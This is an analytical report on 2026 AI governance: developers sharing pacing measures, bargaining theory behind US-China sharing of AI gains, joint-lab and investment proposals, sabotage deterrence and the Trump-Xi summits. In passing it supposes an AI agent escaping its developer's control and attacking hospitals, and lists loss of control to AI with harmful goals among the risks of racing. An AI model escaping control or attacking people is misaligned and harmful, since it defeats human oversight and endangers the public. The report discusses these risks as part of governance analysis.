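At the end of September, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei went further in a November essay, outlining legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, pace frontier AI development, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

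Anthropic has begun to work with outside evaluators, but competition limits what they can publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Drexler recommends this kind of structured transparency, but competitors have to trust METR's judgment because they cannot check the evidence themselves.

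Developers have since shared some sensitive information directly. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as accepting that publishing the record would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

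Anthropic responded on 4 December with its own record. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed shared measures but warned that basing a limit on loss has drawbacks. Loss leaves out the second stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a developer could respect the limit and still make its models much more capable.

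Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought such a limit would be good but weaker than other ways of pacing, partly because developers could cheat. For example, a very capable model that never used the letter Z would score badly on ordinary text and seem less advanced than it was. The exchange of records was nevertheless a small act of cooperation. OpenAI gave its competitors useful information without a contract, and Anthropic reciprocated within weeks.

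## Proposals and talks on sharing AI between states

When American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in 2026, they talked mainly about its dangers, and neither government publicly offered the other a share of the gains. Researchers have proposed sharing them through a joint laboratory, a multinational company, foreign shareholdings and several kinds of aid. All of these proposals face the commitment problem, because no court could make the winner of an AI race keep a promise to share.

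### Why a promised half may shrink

War is costly, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states sometimes fail to do so. One of his answers is that a state that grows stronger after a settlement will want better terms, and both sides know this in advance. The declining state may then attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" later.

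Before 1914, for example, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for peace. But nobody would have believed the promise, because once Russia was stronger, Austria-Hungary would have had to put up with a more aggressive Russian policy. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the First World War by itself, but thinks it made Germany more willing to risk a world war.

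Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) works out how large a shift in power has to be to cause a conflict. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two states agree to split the gains from AI equally. If they contested the division today, by war or sabotage, each would have a 50% chance of winning everything but would lose a tenth of the total to the conflict itself. Each could therefore expect 40% from a contest, which is less than the 50% it gets under the agreement.

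Suppose the leader's AI will soon raise its odds of winning to 95%. A contest will then be worth 85% to the leader, so it will accept no less, and its rival can get at most 15%. The rival can foresee this, so it does better by contesting now, while a contest is still worth 40% to it. The table shows how the result depends on the leader's later odds.

| Leader's later odds | Most its rival can get later | Rival's best choice today |
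|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | Wait |
| 70% | 40% | Either |
| 80% | 30% | Contest |
| 95% | 15% | Contest |

In Powell's terms, bargaining fails when the shift in power is larger than what the two sides save by avoiding conflict. Here they save 20% of the total, but the leader's position improves by 45%.

Even 15% is optimistic, because it assumes that the weaker state can get the best terms the stronger one would accept. In Fearon's version, the stronger state makes the demands. The weaker state might end up with nothing, because its 5% chance of winning would not be worth the losses from a conflict.

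Powell's rule applies to the shift before the two sides can bargain again. If the leader's odds rose by a few points at a time, its declining rival would keep collecting a share and have less reason to fight over any one step. Very fast progress in AI would remove these intermediate steps.

### What abundance changes

If AI multiplies total value by a thousand, the incentive to cooperate depends on how a conflict would affect that growth. The next table gives value in multiples of today's total.

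| If the rival contests now | Value of contesting | Value of waiting for 15% |
|---|---|---|
| The growth never happens | 0.4 | 150 |
| The growth happens anyway | 400 | 150 |

In the top row, even a threefold expansion would solve the problem. In the bottom row, abundance makes no difference, because both choices bring a share of the same larger total. Between these extremes, waiting is better if a conflict would destroy more than 62.5% of the later wealth. A war that ruined Taiwan's chip factories might destroy that much, but a cyberattack that only set back the leader's project would not, so the cyberattack would be more tempting.

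Diminishing returns also favour waiting, because a contest is a gamble. Under the satiable function used earlier for Drexler's argument, a guaranteed 15% of a thousandfold total brings a state within 0.3% of complete satisfaction, while a 50% chance of the whole total is worth only about half as much. But the 15% would not be guaranteed if the leader could take everything while losing little.

The leader could try to pay its rival in advance, but this works less well the more wealth AI is going to create. In the bottom row of the table, the rival needs another 250 units to make waiting worthwhile, and the whole world has only one unit to give today.

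Fearon mentions that a state could also hand over some of its sources of future strength. Great powers used to do this with territory, letting rivals take some land when they gained some themselves. The equivalent in AI would be sharing models and computing power before anyone has won. But such a transfer can leave the giver fearing that the recipient will use its new strength to demand more. Partly for this reason, Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939, and Finland and the Soviet Union went to war. An American government that gave China its best models would have a similar worry.

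### Four designs

The designs differ mainly in whether they share AI itself or the money it earns. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two governments jointly back the world's best laboratory. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought draw on the example of Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes letting people and governments everywhere buy shares in the leading companies. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Claire Dennis and colleagues, compares ways of extending the gains to countries that don't develop advanced AI.

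| Design | What countries share | When | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint laboratory | The model, the research and the computing power to run it | Throughout development | Each side already holds the model |
| Multinational project | Ownership, votes and use | From the time a country joins | A treaty, and members' power to withhold money or equipment |
| Open global investment | Profits | Investors buy shares now and collect later | The host country's property law |
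| Benefit sharing | Computing power, use of AI systems, or money | Whenever the provider chooses | Usually only the provider's goodwill |

Goldstein and Salib note that copying software costs almost nothing, so the leading country could bring its rival level at once by giving it its best model. But a country could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret. They therefore propose merging a leading American laboratory with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and giving the merged laboratory so much talent and computing power that neither country could do better alone. Each country would adapt the shared model to its own politics and values. The two countries would also split the computing power for running AI roughly equally, since a country that could run 10,000 times as many copies of the same model would still dominate.

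Supporters of sharing AI between states prefer it to disarmament because AI is useful for nearly everything. A country that gives up advanced AI loses the medicines and growth it would have brought, whereas giving up missiles frees money for other uses, such as schools.

In the bargaining example, the joint laboratory would keep the odds even, so neither side would have to trust a promise about the future. If the project broke up and each side's odds then matched its share of the computing power, the weaker side could accept a division as unequal as 70 to 30. The actual division has been much more unequal. In 2025, a partial count of the world's AI supercomputers by the research group Epoch AI placed about 75% of their capacity in the United States and 15% in China. For an equal split, the United States would have had to give China another 30% of that capacity, while American policy was to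 limit the chips China could buy.

The proposal is still vulnerable to secret projects. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme. A hidden AI project could be even harder to find, because it could use an ordinary commercial data centre. Goldstein and Salib expect government funding to keep the joint laboratory ahead of any competitor, but American technology companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI infrastructure. Even if countries had equal technology, one might use it more aggressively to build factories and weapons.

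Intelsat is a more modest model that has worked. Eleven countries founded it in 1964, and an American company, Comsat, owned 61% of it and managed the system. As other countries joined and invested, the American share fell, and the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 limited any one member to 40% of the votes. The allies helped the United States pay for a global network and got satellites sooner than they could have built their own.

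The Soviet Union, the main rival, however, stayed out of Intelsat and set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Even some Intelsat members wanted more independence. When France and Germany needed a rocket for their Symphonie satellites, the United States insisted that the satellites not compete commercially with Intelsat. This condition strengthened European support for building the Ariane rocket.

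An AI project of this kind could suit countries that control part of the chip supply. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the Netherlands could withhold them if the United States broke its promises. Few other small countries would have such a strong way to enforce an agreement. But a project that admitted only American allies would increase the combined lead of the United States and its allies over China, which would worsen the commitment problem between the two great powers.

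Bostrom's proposal needs the fewest new institutions, because companies already sell shares to foreigners. He would add stronger company governance, government rules for responsible development, and protection against expropriation. Investors would own their shares before anyone won the race, which is better than relying on the winner to be generous afterward.

The shares would still be only as safe as the law of the country where the company operates. Suppose a Chinese fund owned half of the leading American developer, and China would get only 15% of the gains if the United States seized the shares. In the bargaining example, where contesting now is worth 40%, China should wait only if it is at least 71% sure that the United States would respect its ownership. Chinese officials know that Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after the invasion of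 Ukraine in 2022. A government that seizes one country's assets normally frightens away other investors, but a country that AI had made a thousand times richer might no longer need them. Owning shares also would not reduce the fear of what the winner could do with its power.

Dennis and colleagues divide benefit sharing into three approaches: providing resources such as computing power and data, giving wider access to AI systems, and transferring some of the profits. The best choice depends on the aim. Money can help a poor country grow, but a country that wants to develop its own technology needs chips and skilled people. A provider may also share benefits to attract partners for its preferred AI rules.

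Robert Trager and colleagues had earlier suggested a way to enforce such rules in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international body would certify whether a country regulates its AI developers properly. Members would then refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, or to sell those countries specialised chips. This resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but improves on it because losing certification would harm even a great power. However, other countries would have to be willing to do without American or Chinese AI, and few could manage that for long.

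### Whether sharing spreads the danger

A model that can design medicines may also help someone design a pathogen, so every additional holder adds risk. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare advanced chips to uranium and urge governments to track chips and guard model weights, the files that contain a trained model, against terrorists and other rogue actors. If each holder of a dangerous model independently had a 2% chance of losing it to thieves in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 4% with two holders and 18% with ten. India set a discouraging precedent for sharing technology when it used a research reactor supplied by Canada to make plutonium for a bomb.

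Sharing money avoids most of this risk. So does letting foreigners use a model over the internet, since the provider keeps the weights, can watch for misuse and can cut off anyone who breaks the rules. Both suit countries that mainly want growth or better healthcare, but they are much less convincing to a rival great power, which would be relying on a service that its adversary could switch off during a crisis. In general, the forms of sharing that are safest for the giver are the easiest to take back, and so do least to solve the commitment problem.

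The joint laboratory would create fewer new dangers than sharing with dozens of countries, because China and the United States both already have advanced developers. Goldstein and Salib also argue that two governments with nothing to gain from hurrying could spend more on keeping AI under control. That argument is strong if racing is the main danger. If theft is the main danger, the case for the laboratory depends on whether it replaces other projects or adds one more, staffed by people from two countries that spy on each other.

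The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues' volume, think traditional arms control would also fail. Military and civilian AI are so alike that inspectors would have to see a country's economic and military secrets to tell them apart. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would use watermarks or special hardware to make military systems recognisable. Companies would join because governments would pay more for approved products and keep outsiders out of valuable markets. The cartel would share gains among its members at the expense of everyone else, which may make it easier to start than a scheme that shared them more widely.

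### Threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to restrain each other by threatening sabotage. If one state seemed close to using AI to dominate the rest, the others could corrupt its training runs, hack its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think the leading powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they recommend that states spell out how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them.

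The threat of sabotage doesn't depend on an agreement to share wealth, although it could help to enforce one. In the bargaining example, the rival's share shrinks to 15% because the leader can win a later conflict while losing only 10% of the total. If sabotage could raise that loss to 45%, the rival could again hold out for half.

Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* discusses a paper on large, rapid shifts of power by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro. They argue that a state can usually deter a rival from seeking a decisive weapon if its intelligence is good enough to detect the attempt, and that preventive wars happen when it cannot be sure whether the rival is seeking one. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 to stop weapons programmes that no longer existed.

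AI would make such mistakes easy. Suppose a rival makes a bid for dominance in 5% of years, and intelligence agencies detect 90% of real bids but raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. About two-thirds of their alarms would be false. Destroying a data centre would leave the researchers' knowledge intact, and the country might rebuild in secret. Goldstein and Salib point out that experts still disagree about whether a state could disable a rival's AI without starting a full-scale war.

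In Kreps and colleagues' volume, Karl Mueller describes three ways to prevent an attack on an AI project. A country can threaten retaliation, protect its facilities, or make peace more attractive by sharing technology or letting a rival see what it is doing. Threats are less effective against covert sabotage, since the victim may not know whom to punish. A leading country therefore has some reason to consider sharing even if it has no interest in fairness.

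*Against racing to AGI* relies more on persuasion. It argues that racing makes five catastrophes more likely: preventive war, loss of control to AI with harmful goals, deliberate misuse, a breakdown of society after a series of shocks, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. It acknowledges that carefully designed deterrence might help, but recommends cooperation, which it argues would probably deliver most of the benefits that states hope to get by racing.

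A government must accept much of that argument before it changes course, but a threat of sabotage works if the government merely fears it. The American government did not seem persuaded in 2025, when it put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI strategy. Threats are also dangerous, because a state that expects sabotage may hide its project or strike first. Neither approach depends on how much wealth AI will create.

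### China's offers to other countries

China has promised to share AI mainly with developing countries. In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping them build their capacity to use AI. A year later, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based there. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. An accompanying action plan called for shared infrastructure, open-source models and help for poorer countries, but did not commit China to a specific amount of money or computing power.

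At the 2026 conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese state media and commentators suggested that the Trump administration wanted talks on AI because these partnerships had made it afraid of falling behind. On that account, sharing AI with other countries had improved China's position in the race.

The United States has a similar programme. In July 2025, Trump ordered his officials to promote exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software, partly to reduce other countries' reliance on America's rivals. Developing countries may benefit from this competition, as some did when the superpowers competed to supply research reactors in the 1950s. But the competition gives China and the United States no reason to race less hard against each other.

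### Three meetings in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. The table gives the main results.

| Meeting | What they announced or discussed on AI |
|---|---|
| Beijing, May | They discussed guardrails but signed nothing |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | Human control of AI, and "minimum guardrails" |

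After the Beijing meeting, a research centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising". Stan (2026) was less impressed, noting in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the talks had led to no signed agreement or chip shipments.

The Washington meeting produced more, including a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official list from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House used almost the same words but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports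 no major breakthrough, but quotes analysts who thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

The word "benefits" is the closest either text comes to mentioning shared gains, and the governments agreed only to exchange views on those benefits. The Chinese list contains no joint research, computing power or money for AI. It does include mutual tariff cuts on $30 billion of trade and the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta, so the two governments were willing to exchange benefits in less sensitive areas.

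The incident channel could still be useful. If an AI agent escaped its Chinese developer's control and attacked American hospitals, Beijing could quickly explain that it had not ordered the attack. This would help with another cause of war that Fearon identified, which is that each government knows things about itself that the other does not. But a government that had ordered the attack would also claim it was an accident, so the message would be more convincing with evidence. The channel does not solve the commitment problem, because what a rival intends today does not guarantee what it will do once it is stronger.

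In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination to prevent the risks of AI and keep it under human control at all times, according to Xinhua's Russian-language report *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two leaders still agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

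Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, reported the most specific result. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would extend a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. However, Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the new agreement would work.

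Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The agreement may have been easy to reach because neither government gave up much. Neither wants software to start a war by itself, and both can still develop AI as fast as they like. The agreement would be hard to verify, since an inspector cannot tell from the outside whether a person or a program will give a weapon its final order.

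The talks were therefore mainly about common danger, and even on that they produced only small commitments. The two leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne reported that the planned tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce seemed to depend on that meeting.
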